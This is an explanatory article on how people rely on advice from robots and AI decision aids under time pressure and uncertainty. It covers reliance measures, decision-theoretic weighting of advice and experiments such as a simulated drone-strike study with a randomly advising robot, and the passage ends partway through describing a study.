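# Human Reliance on Robot Advice Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty

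## What counts as relying on a robot's advice?

Human reliance on robot advice is how much people let a robot's recommendation settle or change their own choices. The subject grew out of engineering research on how operators use automatic systems and psychological research on how people take advice from one another. Reliance matters most when the person makes the final decision, neither the person nor the robot can be sure of the answer, and time is short, as in search and rescue. Few experiments combine a physical robot with a deadline, so much of the evidence comes from decision aids, programs that show a recommendation on a screen.

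Suppose a searcher and a robot reach a fork in a smoke-filled building. Someone is trapped down one of the two corridors, and they have ten seconds to pick one. The searcher thinks she heard knocking on the left, which is her first opinion. The robot advises going right, based on its heat sensor. At the deadline she takes one corridor, which is her final choice. Afterwards she may find out which corridor the person was in. If she never does, she gets no feedback and knows little more about the robot than she did before.

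### Trust, reliance and agreement

Trust is the searcher's attitude that the robot will help her when she is uncertain and vulnerable, while reliance is acting on its advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly distinguishes accepting vulnerability to another party from acting on that party's advice. The two often go together, but Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or effort. A searcher who thinks poorly of the robot may still follow it because she has no time to listen at both corridors. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites earlier work in which trust stayed level while reliance rose with complexity and uncertainty. It also cites work in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, though the label changed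 neither their accuracy nor their reliance. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor measure of reliance, which is better measured by recording people's choices.

Overreliance means accepting advice that one should have rejected, and underreliance means rejecting advice that one should have accepted. Researchers usually decide which advice people should have accepted by checking afterwards whether it was correct. This is convenient but a little unfair, because it ignores how much weight the advice deserved beforehand. If a robot is right nine times in ten and someone follows it the one time it is wrong, this method counts her as overrelying, even though her decision may have been sensible.

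Agreement alone does not show reliance. If the searcher was already inclined to go right and the robot also recommended right, her going right does not show whether the robot influenced her. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found high agreement with little sign of reliance. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays of dogs with an on-screen AI aid and no time limit, and eight of them recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The final diagnoses of these eight matched the AI's on 89% of the findings, but they revised only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they had first disagreed with it. Only about 7% of the findings were present, so the radiologists and the AI mostly agreed on "absent" before the radiologists saw the AI's diagnoses.

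### Switch rate and weight of advice

The usual remedy is to look only at disagreements and measure the switch rate, the share in which the person abandons a first choice for the machine's. Suppose the searcher and the robot face twenty forks. Their first choices match at twelve and differ at eight, and she switches to the robot's choice at six of those eight. Her switch rate is 6/8, or 0.75, while her final choices agree with the robot's at 18 of the 20 forks, or 0.90. The two measures also differed in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), where people saw advice from several AI systems at once. In one condition, agreement was 0.90 and the switch rate was 0.74 on one task, while on another task agreement was 0.85 and the switch rate was 0.38.

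A switch rate says nothing about whether the switches were wise. For that, researchers sort the disagreements by who was right:

| First choice | Robot's advice | Final choice | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) turns these outcomes into rates. Suppose the robot was right in five of the eight disagreements and wrong in three, and the searcher switched to its answer in four of the five and two of the three. Her underreliance is 1/5, the share of right answers she rejected, and her overreliance is 2/3, the share of wrong answers she accepted. With two corridors, one party must be right whenever they disagree, but with more options both can be wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) used questions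 with five options in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* and counted a switch from one wrong answer to another as overreliance.

Some studies include cases in which the person and the robot agreed from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of AI advice, ten of which use an older definition that compares only the advice with the final choice. Under that definition, a searcher who picks the wrong corridor, hears the robot recommend the same one and keeps her choice has overrelied. Another ten studies exclude her case because her initial choice did not conflict with the advice. Two papers can therefore report different rates of overreliance for the same behaviour.

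For numerical judgements the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the searcher first estimates that the trapped person is 40 metres away, the robot's estimate is 60, and she settles on 55, the weight is (55 − 40)/(60 − 40), or 0.75. This means she moved three quarters of the way to the robot's estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it fully, a value above 1 means she overshot it, and a negative value means she moved away from it.

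The formula can give extreme weights when the advice is close to the first estimate. Bo and colleagues recruited 400 people online, who saw text advice from the language model GPT-4o and worked without a countdown. One participant guessed that a jar held 600 beans, saw advice of 544 and then answered 4,480, for a weight of about −69. The researchers dropped weights beyond 5 in either direction. The share of estimates that showed reliance depends on the definition of reliance. It was 79.7% if any real movement towards the advice counts, 60.7% if people must move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they must adopt the advice almost completely. The weights also tended to cluster near 0 and 1, so an average in the middle may not describe anyone.

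Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, use a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. They divide the distance moved by the sum of the distance moved and the distance still left to the advice. The searcher's numbers again give 0.75, or 15/(15 + 5). But the variant doesn't distinguish moving toward the advice from moving away from it. If she had gone from 40 down to 30 after hearing 60, it would give 0.25, as if she had partly followed the robot, while the usual formula would give −0.5.

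### Answer, advice, answer

Both measures require an answer given before the person sees the advice. Most experimenters get one by having people answer alone, see the advice and then answer again, as 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis did. Psychologists call this a judge–advisor system, in which the judge decides and the advisor only recommends.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) shows how a first answer, given before any advice, helps measure reliance. In the first experiment, 150 people judged criminal cases online with the help of a fictitious AI system and no stated deadline. When the system was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing its assessment reached the verdict that the testimony supported. After seeing the assessment, 43.2% of the same people gave that verdict. The advice must account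 for much of the drop, since little else had changed except that people now answered by confirming or modifying the system's proposal.

The other group saw the wrong assessment before giving any judgement, and only 36.8% then judged correctly. Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, so the gap between 66.2% and 36.8% is good evidence of an average effect. It doesn't show which people in the second group changed their minds, because no one recorded what they thought before they saw the assessment. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, ran a similar comparison with trainee teachers and on-screen advice, and reports helpful and harmful changes of answer only for the group that judged first.

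A control group can partly make up for the loss. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) infers acceptance by comparing people who receive advice with others who work without AI. For example, if a robot recommends going right at a fork, 40% of searchers might go right without the advice and 80% with it. The advice has then raised the share going right by 40 percentage points out of a possible 60, an acceptance rate of two thirds. This rate describes the searchers as a group, not any individual searcher.

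Asking people for an answer before they see the advice also changes the behaviour under study. Yan's trainee teachers reproduced misleading advice completely in 25.8% of cases when they had judged first, and in 46.8% when the advice came first. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists confirmed 65% of the findings that the AI flagged when they had committed to a judgement beforehand, and 71% when they had not. So the design that measures reliance best probably understates it for situations in which the robot gives its advice first, as a robot with a heat sensor may well do.

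With a deadline as short as ten seconds, people barely have time to give both an unaided and an aided answer. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and collected the unaided estimates two weeks before the aided ones. This left the whole time limit for the aided answer. However, a person's estimates drift a little even without advice, and the formula counts that drift as a response to the advice.

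### The narrower usage in alarm research

In research on alarms, "reliance" has a narrower meaning. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler's *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* defines compliance as acting because an alarm has gone off, and reliance as not acting because none has. If a robot sounds an alarm at dangerous corridors, a searcher who turns back at the alarm is complying, and one who enters a corridor without checking it because the robot is silent is relying. Both terms describe a change from what the person would do without an alarm system, so the experimenters included blocks of unaided trials as a baseline.

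The distinction is useful because the two behaviours can occur separately. In one experiment, sixty students searched blurred images for a target digit. Each image was on screen for two seconds and was preceded by a red or green cue. In one condition, the red "threat" cue was right 75% of the time and the green "no threat" cue 90% of the time, yet the students showed no reliance on the green cue. The word "reliance" is rarely used so narrowly elsewhere, and here it covers both acting on a machine's signal and holding back because there is no signal.

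Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, add a distinction between complying with an alarm blindly and verifying it first. A person who hears a smoke detector and leaves at once complies blindly, while one who looks for smoke before leaving has verified the alarm. Both leave, but the second person used the detector as a reason to look. The distinction matters under time pressure because looking takes time.

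### Time pressure, uncertainty and what resembles them

Time pressure is a time limit short enough to reduce the checking or thinking a person would otherwise do. A ten-second limit puts the searcher under pressure if she needs twenty seconds to listen at both corridors, but not if she needs five. Rosbach and colleagues worked out that entering an estimate would take about seven seconds, then set their countdown at ten, the pace of the fastest person in a pilot test. The image blurred after three quarters of the time had passed. They still accepted late answers, so their experts worked under pressure without a hard deadline.

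Researchers often use "time pressure" and "time stress" interchangeably, which they should avoid. Stress is a person's reaction. It can arise without a time limit, and a practised searcher may feel little of it with ten seconds left. High stakes are different from both because they concern how much depends on the outcome. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that financial stakes made people more likely to override AI advice. If an experiment raised the stakes and shortened the time together, researchers could not tell which change had affected reliance.

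Difficulty is how hard the options are to tell apart, and it remains even without time pressure. Two corridors that look and sound alike would still be hard to choose between after an hour. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026) treat time pressure, task complexity and conflicting information as separate features of 24 workplace scenarios. But each scenario had its own fixed mixture of these features, so their results are associations, as they acknowledge, and cannot isolate the effect of time.

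Uncertainty means not knowing which option is right. If the searcher knows that the robot has picked the right corridor in eight cases out of ten, she is uncertain but knows the odds. If she met the robot a minute ago, she doesn't know the odds either, and this kind of uncertainty is called ambiguity. Experimenters often leave participants in this position. Agudo and colleagues did not tell participants that the system was right two times in three. Schuler and Yang also withheld the odds, but they gave feedback after each of 100 ten-second trials, so participants could estimate the odds as they went. Yan's trainee teachers could not do this because they got no feedback on individual items.

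### Scripted robots and current ones

Most robots in advice experiments are scripted or controlled by a hidden operator, and the experimenters plan the robots' errors in advance. They need to know when the advice is wrong to measure overreliance, and they need to give people the same advice to compare them. Researchers who study decision aids also use simulation, as in seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, which used a simulated AI. Such a study shows how people respond to a chosen pattern of right and wrong advice, but not how often a working robot would err or whether its errors would be as easy to spot.

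By late 2026, general-purpose AI models could control robots, as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models do. But a robot that moves and handles things well may not give good advice, and experiments with scripted machines don't establish how people would respond to advice from a robot controlled by one of these models.

A robot that runs on a language model can also discuss its advice, which a scripted one usually cannot. The searcher could ask why it recommends the right-hand corridor, and the answer might include a point in favour of the left. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the standard measures fit such exchanges badly, because influence builds up over several turns and a person may accept the reasons while rejecting the recommendation. After an hour of discussion, it would be hard to separate the searcher's first opinion from the robot's advice. In ten seconds there is time for only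 one recommendation and perhaps one question, so the switch rate remains usable when time is shortest.

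## How much weight does a robot's advice deserve?

Whether a searcher relies too much on a robot depends on how much weight its advice deserved before anyone knew the answer. For a choice between two options, a short calculation gives that weight if the searcher knows how often they and the robot are each correct.

### Multiplying the odds

Suppose the trapped person is equally likely to be in corridor A or corridor B. The searcher, who is correct at 70% of forks, picks A. The robot, which is correct at 80%, recommends B. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

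This disagreement can arise in two ways. If the person is in B, the searcher is wrong and the robot is right, with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If the person is in A, the searcher is right and the robot is wrong, with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The person is therefore in B in 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, of such cases.

The calculation is quicker in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The robot's advice gives odds of 80 to 20, or 4, in favour of B. The searcher's opinion gives odds of 30 to 70, or 3/7. Multiplying them gives 12/7, again a probability of about 63%. If both had chosen B, the odds would be 4 × 7/3, or 28/3, a probability of about 90%.

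Shapley and Grofman prove in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* that, if judgements are independent and the options equally likely, a group should weight each vote in proportion to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's accuracy. The logarithm lets the group add weights instead of multiplying odds. The robot's weight is 1.39 and the searcher's is 0.85, so the robot outweighs the searcher alone but not two equally skilled searchers who both choose A. A robot that is correct half the time has a weight of zero, so its advice should not affect the decision.

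Time pressure changes the calculation. If hurrying cuts the searcher's accuracy to 60% and leaves the robot's at 80%, the odds for B become 4 × 2/3, and its probability rises to about 73%. B was already the better choice for this searcher, but hurrying can reverse the choice for a more skilled one. Someone who is correct 85% of the time should keep her own answer when this robot disagrees, but if time pressure cuts her accuracy to 65%, she should take the robot's. Relying more on a robot under time pressure can therefore be correct, although the robot's advice would also deserve less weight if its sensor needed time to scan. Only experiments can show whether people actually rely more on robots when hurried.

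### Votes and confidence

If the searcher and the robot each give only a vote, the searcher's vote doesn't make the final choice more accurate. The robot's vote has more weight, so it should decide every disagreement. Always following the robot is therefore the best policy, and it is correct 80% of the time.

The searcher can contribute if she knows when she is likely to be correct. Suppose her 70% is an average across two kinds of fork. At half of them she hears clear knocking and is correct 85% of the time, and at the rest she is correct 55% of the time. She should trust herself when she hears clear knocking and the robot when she doesn't, which makes her correct at 82.5% of all forks.

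*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of reasoning to define appropriate reliance as the rate at which an ideally rational person with the same information would follow the machine when the two disagree. Following it more often than that is overreliance, and following it less often is underreliance. With bare votes, the appropriate rate for the searcher is 100%, even though the robot is wrong in 37% of the disagreements. This definition avoids judging her unfairly by hindsight.

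When she can tell clear knocking from guesswork, the appropriate rate of following the robot falls to about 62% of disagreements. But if she chose those disagreements at random, she would be correct only 76% of the time, which is worse than always obeying the robot. Guo and colleagues call the loss from following the robot in the wrong disagreements discrimination loss, and they measure it separately from the loss due to following too often or too seldom.

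Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions based on noisy evidence, gives the upper limit. Its measure of sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence under one answer and the average under the other, in standard deviations. For an unbiased choice between equally likely options, accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05, and 80% to about 1.68. If both parties report the full strength of independent evidence, the ideal combination has a sensitivity of

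√(d₁² + d₂²) = √(1.05² + 1.68²) ≈ 1.98,

or an accuracy of about 84%.

A robot that gives only "A" or "B" discards some of this information. The searcher's best response is to change how much evidence she demands, accepting faint knocking in the corridor that the robot recommends and requiring loud knocking in the other. The supplement *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the exact formulas for this strategy. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, offer a close approximation, √(d₁² + d₂² − 0.3d₁d₂). Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe several cruder strategies, including settling disagreements with a coin toss and giving both parties' evidence equal weight. Applied to the searcher and the robot, the formulas give these accuracies:

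| How the final choice is made | Searcher correct 70% alone | Hurried searcher correct 60% alone |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss at each disagreement | 75% | 70% |
| Always the robot's answer | 80% | 80% |
| Bare robot answer, ideal use of the searcher's own evidence | 82% | 80% |
| Graded evidence from both, equal weights | 83% | 78% |
| Graded evidence from both, ideal weights | 84% | 81% |

Combining a person's judgment with a robot's improves accuracy only slightly even at best, and haste removes most of the gain. A hurried searcher who gives her own evidence as much weight as the robot's does worse than if she had left the decision to the robot. Meyer and Kuchar find the largest gains when person and aid are about equally sensitive. If the aid's sensitivity (d′) is 2 and the person's is 1, the best possible combination reaches only 2.06, which improves accuracy by less than one percentage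 point. Small errors in weighting can then lose more accuracy than the second opinion adds. *Optimally interacting minds* (2010) found the same pattern in pairs of people judging faint visual signals. Pairs who could talk freely did better than their better member if their sensitivities were similar, but worse if they were very different. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports that people with on-screen aids usually fall short of the best possible combination, and by the most when the aid is most reliable and the task is hardest.

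Some direct evidence suggests that confidence matters. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a statistical formula to combine the separate answers of neuroscientists and language models, so no one saw any advice. The task was to tell genuine summaries of studies from versions with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, yet adding an expert improved every team of models. When the confidence ratings were left out, adding an expert no longer reliably helped. In a second task, labelling noisy images, leaving out confidence did not harm mixed teams of people and image classifiers, apparently because the classifiers almost always reported high confidence. If a robot is equally confident in all its advice, its confidence gives no indication of which advice deserves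 more weight.

### Shared errors

The odds rule fails if the same thing misleads both parties. For example, a hot, banging pipe in corridor B could fool both the searcher's ears and the robot's heat sensor. In the extreme case, the robot is correct at every fork where the searcher is correct, and at some where she is wrong. Out of 100 forks, both are then correct at 70, only the robot at 10, and neither at 20. They agree at 90 forks and are correct at 70 of those, or 78%, rather than the 90% expected if their errors were independent. When they disagree, the robot is always correct. Shared errors make agreement weaker evidence, but they aren't enough reason to ignore the more accurate party.

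Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimated how far people and machines share their errors. People and image-recognition networks labelled the same noisy pictures separately, and a statistical model combined their answers. The correlation between a person's and a network's underlying confidence was about 0.4, against about 0.7 for two people. With a correlation of ρ, the ideal combination becomes

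√((d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂)/(1 − ρ²)).

If the searcher's and the robot's errors have a correlation of 0.4, the ideal accuracy of their combined judgment falls from 84% to about 81%. A correlation of 0.7 removes almost all the gain over using the robot alone. A searcher listening for knocks and a robot measuring heat may share fewer errors than they would if both looked at the same picture, but someone would have to measure that.

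Calibrated probabilities don't settle how much weight a robot's advice deserves. A party's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, the events it gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that any fixed rule for turning several parties' calibrated probabilities into a choice will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same one.

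Going with whoever is surer can produce worse results than following either party alone, even when both are calibrated. Suppose the searcher and the robot face 225 forks. Each is 90% sure at 100 forks and correct at 90 of them, and 80% sure at the other 125 and correct at 100 of those. Both are therefore calibrated, and each is correct at 190 forks, or 84%. Suppose also that they disagree at only 20 forks, with the surer party wrong at all of them, and that both are wrong at 25 others. Going with the surer party then gives the correct answer at only 180 forks, or 80%. No one could predict this from the confidence figures alone, because they reflect each party's record whether or not the other agrees, not its record when they disagree.

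Peng and colleagues identify two ways to avoid this problem. One is to learn from past cases how the two parties' answers are related, which requires feedback a searcher may never get. The other is to let one party decide and have the other overrule it only when certain. For example, a searcher who can see that corridor B has collapsed should ignore advice to enter it. Being 95% sure is not enough for the guarantee to hold, though it may well be enough in practice.

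### Unequal costs and rare targets

The better choice depends on how harmful each mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose that entering B wrongly does twice as much harm as entering A wrongly, perhaps because B's floor is weak. If the probability of B being right is 63%, entering B has an expected harm of 0.37 × 2, or 0.74, and entering A has one of 0.63 × 1, or 0.63. The searcher should take A, even though the robot advises B and B is more likely to be right. If haste has cut her accuracy to 60%, B's probability rises to 73%, the expected harms become 0.55 for B and 0.73 for A, and she should follow the robot.

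The calculation so far also started from equal chances. When a robot looks for something rare, most of its alarms may be false even if it seldom makes a mistake. The share of alarms that are correct is called the positive predictive value, and the share of "all clear" results that are correct is called the negative predictive value. Wiczorek and colleagues explain that both depend on how common the target is as well as on how well the device detects it.

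A single figure for a robot's reliability doesn't show how often its alarms are correct compared with its silences. The on-screen aid in Schuler and Yang's simulated drone task was correct in 80 of 100 trials. It raised 21 correct alarms and 9 false ones, missed 11 threats and was correctly silent 59 times. Its alarms were therefore correct 70% of the time and its silences 84% of the time. If threats had appeared in only 5% of trials and the aid had detected them equally well, its overall accuracy would have risen to about 86%, but only about 21% of its alarms would have been correct, compared with 98% of its silences.

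A robot's alarm can be worth following even when it is probably false. If missing a survivor is nine times as bad as searching an empty room, a room is worth searching when the chance of finding someone there exceeds 10%. An alarm raises that chance from 5% to 21%, and silence lowers it to 2%, so the searcher should search the room if the alarm sounds and skip it otherwise.

### Unknown reliability

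A searcher who met the robot a minute ago has no track record to judge it by. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the robot is a poor model, correct 60% of the time, or a good one, correct 95% of the time. For a single choice, she can use the average of 77.5%. If she is correct 70% of the time on her own, she should prefer the robot's answer. Her uncertainty about which model she has matters more once she gets feedback. If the first piece of advice proves wrong, the robot is probably the poor model and its expected accuracy drops to about 64%, so she should return to her own judgement. If the advice proves correct, its expected accuracy rises to about 81%. Abandoning a robot after one error can therefore be sensible for a newcomer, but it would usually be a mistake for someone who has watched it succeed a hundred times.

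### The price of checking

Evaluating advice takes time that the user could spend on the problem. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, illustrate this with invented figures. A decision aid is correct 70% of the time and its user, working alone, 60%. The user considers each piece of advice, accepts half of it more or less at random, and solves the remaining problems in the time left, with only 40% accuracy. Their joint accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 55%, which is worse than either alone.

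Judging which advice to accept helps, but users have to do it well. A user who accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice reaches 66% accuracy, less than if she always followed the advice. On these figures, she would have to accept about 78% of the correct advice and reject about 78% of the wrong advice to do as well. Lehner and colleagues' more promising suggestion is that users first judge their own ability to solve the problem. If they can tell 70% of the time whether they would solve a problem unaided, and turn to the aid only when they expect to fail, joint accuracy reaches 74%. This figure optimistically assumes that the self-assessment takes no time.

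Checking a robot's advice is worthwhile only if the expected gain in accuracy outweighs the harm from the delay. Suppose a searcher must choose between two corridors to reach a trapped person, who will survive if the searcher arrives without delay but die if she takes the wrong corridor. Following the robot at once gives her an 80% chance of choosing correctly, and listening at both corridors for twenty seconds raises it to 90%. In a slow fire, the twenty seconds might cut the chance of survival in the correct corridor to 95%. Checking then saves the person with a probability of 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%, compared with 80% for following the robot at once, so she should listen. In a fast fire, the same delay might cut the chance of survival to 80%. Checking then gives 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%, so she should follow the robot at once.

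Nobody can do this calculation in a burning building, so a team would have to decide beforehand which advice to check. The robot can also do some of the work. *Decision-theoretic human-robot communication* (Kaupp and Makarenko, 2008) applies similar reasoning to decide when exchanging information with a robot is worth a busy operator's attention.

In each ten-second trial of Schuler and Yang's drone task, participants had to keep a drifting circle centred and report threats, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. Checking the photographs for threats meant leaving the circle unattended, and a correct report lost value with every second. Between the first and last quarters of the session, the share of alarms that participants followed without checking rose from 29% to 54%, and the share of silences they followed without checking rose from 44% to 65%. Their average threat score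 fell from 102 to 99 out of a possible 125, while their tracking score rose from 156 to 202 out of 250. Practice at tracking probably accounts for some of that gain, but under this scoring system they lost very little by checking less.

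## What do unsure people do when a robot disagrees with them?

People often have to decide whether to follow a robot's advice without knowing how often the robot is right. When they also doubt their own answer, many defer to the robot, even if its advice is worthless. The most detailed evidence comes from a simulated drone mission.

### Friend or foe

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments in which people had to tell enemies from civilians. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then agreed or disagreed,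 and participants answered and rated their confidence again. Finally, they chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

The researchers programmed the robot to give random advice that contradicted participants in half the trials, whether their answers were right or wrong. They did not tell participants this or give them feedback on their answers. The robot said that it could process such images but was fallible, and that the decisions were up to the participants. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and explained that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths.

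In the laboratory experiment, 135 students worked with a life-sized humanoid robot that either stood in the room or appeared as a projection. In the online experiment, 423 people worked with one of three animated robots on their own screens.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Switch rate when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reported accuracy after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |
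| First confidence in answers later abandoned | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| Final confidence after switching | 48.4 | 54.0 |
| First confidence in answers kept despite disagreement | 66.0 | 67.0 |

When the robot agreed, participants kept their answers at least about 98% of the time in both experiments, so those who switched after a disagreement were responding to the robot and not just having second thoughts. Decisions to fire or withdraw followed a similar pattern, going against participants' first identification after 61.9% of disagreements in the laboratory and 66.7% online.

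If people's first answers in the laboratory were as accurate in trials where the robot disagreed as in the rest, they abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They therefore had some sense of when they were wrong, but about two-thirds of the answers they abandoned had been right. If they had ignored the robot, their accuracy would have stayed at 72%.

The 41.3% reported for the online experiment is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Someone who is right 65.0% of the time and switches in 67.3% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, ends up with 44.8% accuracy. These participants switched more readily when their first answer was wrong, so the true figure was probably somewhat above 44.8%, unless first answers happened to be much more accurate in the trials with disagreement.

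In both experiments, participants had been about 17 points less confident in the answers they abandoned than in those they kept. This doesn't prove that low confidence caused the switching, because the researchers didn't vary confidence separately, but other research is consistent with that explanation. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports that people gave advice more weight when they were less confident in their own estimates. *Mind in the Machine* (2018) reviews earlier experiments in which people conformed more to artificial agents when the task was harder.

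The robot also affected the confidence of people who kept their answers. Their confidence fell by 8 to 9 points when it disagreed with them and rose by about 16 points when it agreed. Neither change was justified, because the robot agreed or disagreed at random.

Participants were less ready to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". The researchers take this as a sign of reluctance to kill, even in a simulation, and suggest that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to refrain from it.

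These experiments tested uncertainty without imposing a deadline. The brief images limited what participants could remember, but the unmarked photograph stayed on the screen for as long as they wanted to think. The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI* nevertheless describes participants as having to make rapid decisions.

People changed their minds in about two-thirds of their disagreements with the robot, and the accuracy of their final choices fell to about 50% in those trials. UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a press release, reports the first figure as a share of people and the second without saying that it covers only trials in which the robot disagreed. Across all trials in the laboratory experiment, final accuracy was about 63%, because people's answers hardly changed when the robot agreed.

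### Competence or authority?

People can conform because they think others may know better (informational conformity) or because they want to fit in or avoid disapproval (normative conformity). In the second case, they may go along with an answer they believe is wrong. Psychologists have looked for normative conformity with versions of Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people heard a group give plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity to robots in such a test, while Salomons and colleagues found some with a different set-up.

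Holbrook and colleagues argue that participants deferred to the robot mainly because they thought it was competent. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent after the task had switched more often. In the online experiment, participants also rated the robot's ability and their own at this particular task from 1 to 5. They gave the robot an average of 3.78 and themselves 2.85, and those who rated the robot further above themselves switched more often.

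These correlations fit the argument but can't establish it. People rated the robot after deciding whether to switch, so those who had followed it may have judged it intelligent to make sense of what they had done. Ratings of intelligence also correlated with ratings of likeability and other qualities, so they may partly reflect a good general impression. People who defer to an authority may also credit it with intelligence. A better test would vary what people learn about the robot's skill before they start and measure how often they switch.

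Other results from the same experiments support the competence interpretation more strongly. One of the online robots was a box-like machine that explained the task aloud but then gave its advice only as text and never commented on participants' choices. The others argued back, thanked people for changing their minds, and repeated their disagreement before the decision to fire. People still switched in 65.1% of disagreements with the box-like machine, which should have had much less effect if social pressure had caused most of the switching. Online participants were also slightly more confident after switching than before, as one would expect if they thought the robot had caught a mistake. Laboratory participants, however, were no more or less confident after switching.

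Perceived competence therefore probably explains much of the deference. Other kinds of authority may also have contributed, because the researchers had introduced even the silent machine as a partner that would help. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that other motives may have played a part.

### Is it a mistake to follow a random robot?

Holbrook and colleagues call their participants' behaviour overtrust. The term fits the outcome, since people would have done better by ignoring the robot. It is less clear that they reasoned badly, because nobody told them the advice was random and they never saw a correct answer. A participant who was right 72% of the time should have switched if she believed the robot was right more often. The stakes don't change this, because in the scenario both kinds of mistake would kill civilians.

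The robot disagreed with participants in half of the 12 trials, which is little evidence that it was faulty. The researchers object that participants might have concluded it was, because of these disagreements and its admission that it could be wrong. But suppose a participant thinks the robot is either right 90% of the time or guessing. A robot that is right 90% of the time would contradict her in about four of the 12 trials, and a guessing robot in about six. Six disagreements are therefore only about 2.2 times as likely if the robot is guessing.

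Her conclusion should depend on what she believed at the start. If she was 80% sure that the robot was good, she should still be 64% sure after the 12 trials and expect it to be right about 76% of the time, which is better than her own record. If she began with even odds, she should expect it to be right only 62% of the time and keep her own answers. She may not know her own record either. If she is only guessing, any robot, good or bad, will contradict her about half the time, so frequent disagreement may mean that her memory is poor.

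Experiments on choosing between advisers suggest that people need feedback to favor accurate advisers over those who agree with them. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, participants chose between an adviser who was often right and one who often agreed with them. In a task about dates, they had no consistent preference without feedback, choosing each about half the time. With feedback, they chose the accurate adviser about 83% of the time.

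People who hear a robot's reasons could in principle judge its reasoning, but bad reasoning doesn't reliably put them off. Polakow, Laban and colleagues (2022), in *Social robot advisors*, had people take advice from two physical robots, one of which made errors of probability. An example of such an error is judging it more likely that someone is both a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. Both robots influenced people's choices. Participants agreed with the illogical robot significantly more than chance would predict in a scenario about an art auction, but not in a detective story.

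Holbrook's participants can reasonably be faulted for giving up so many answers they had real evidence for, but not for failing to detect that the robot was guessing. They had assumed that a robot brought in to help with a task could do it, which is usually sensible but leaves people vulnerable to bad advice when the robot can't.

### A peer, a robot and a computer

People can also rely too little on a partner's advice. In *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021), 75 participants made little use of estimates from a partner that was much better at the task than they were. In each of 66 trials, two red dots appeared on a touch screen one after the other, for a fifth of a second each, and the participant touched the screen to reproduce the distance between them. She then saw her partner's estimate and could choose any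 point between the two estimates as her final answer. Participants received no feedback on accuracy and had no stated time limit.

A third of the participants believed their partner was another person in a nearby room, a third believed it was the humanoid robot iCub, and a third believed it was a computer, but the same algorithm produced the partner's estimates in all three groups. The algorithm's average error was about 10% of the true length, compared with about 20% for the participants. The researchers measured influence the same way as the weight of advice.

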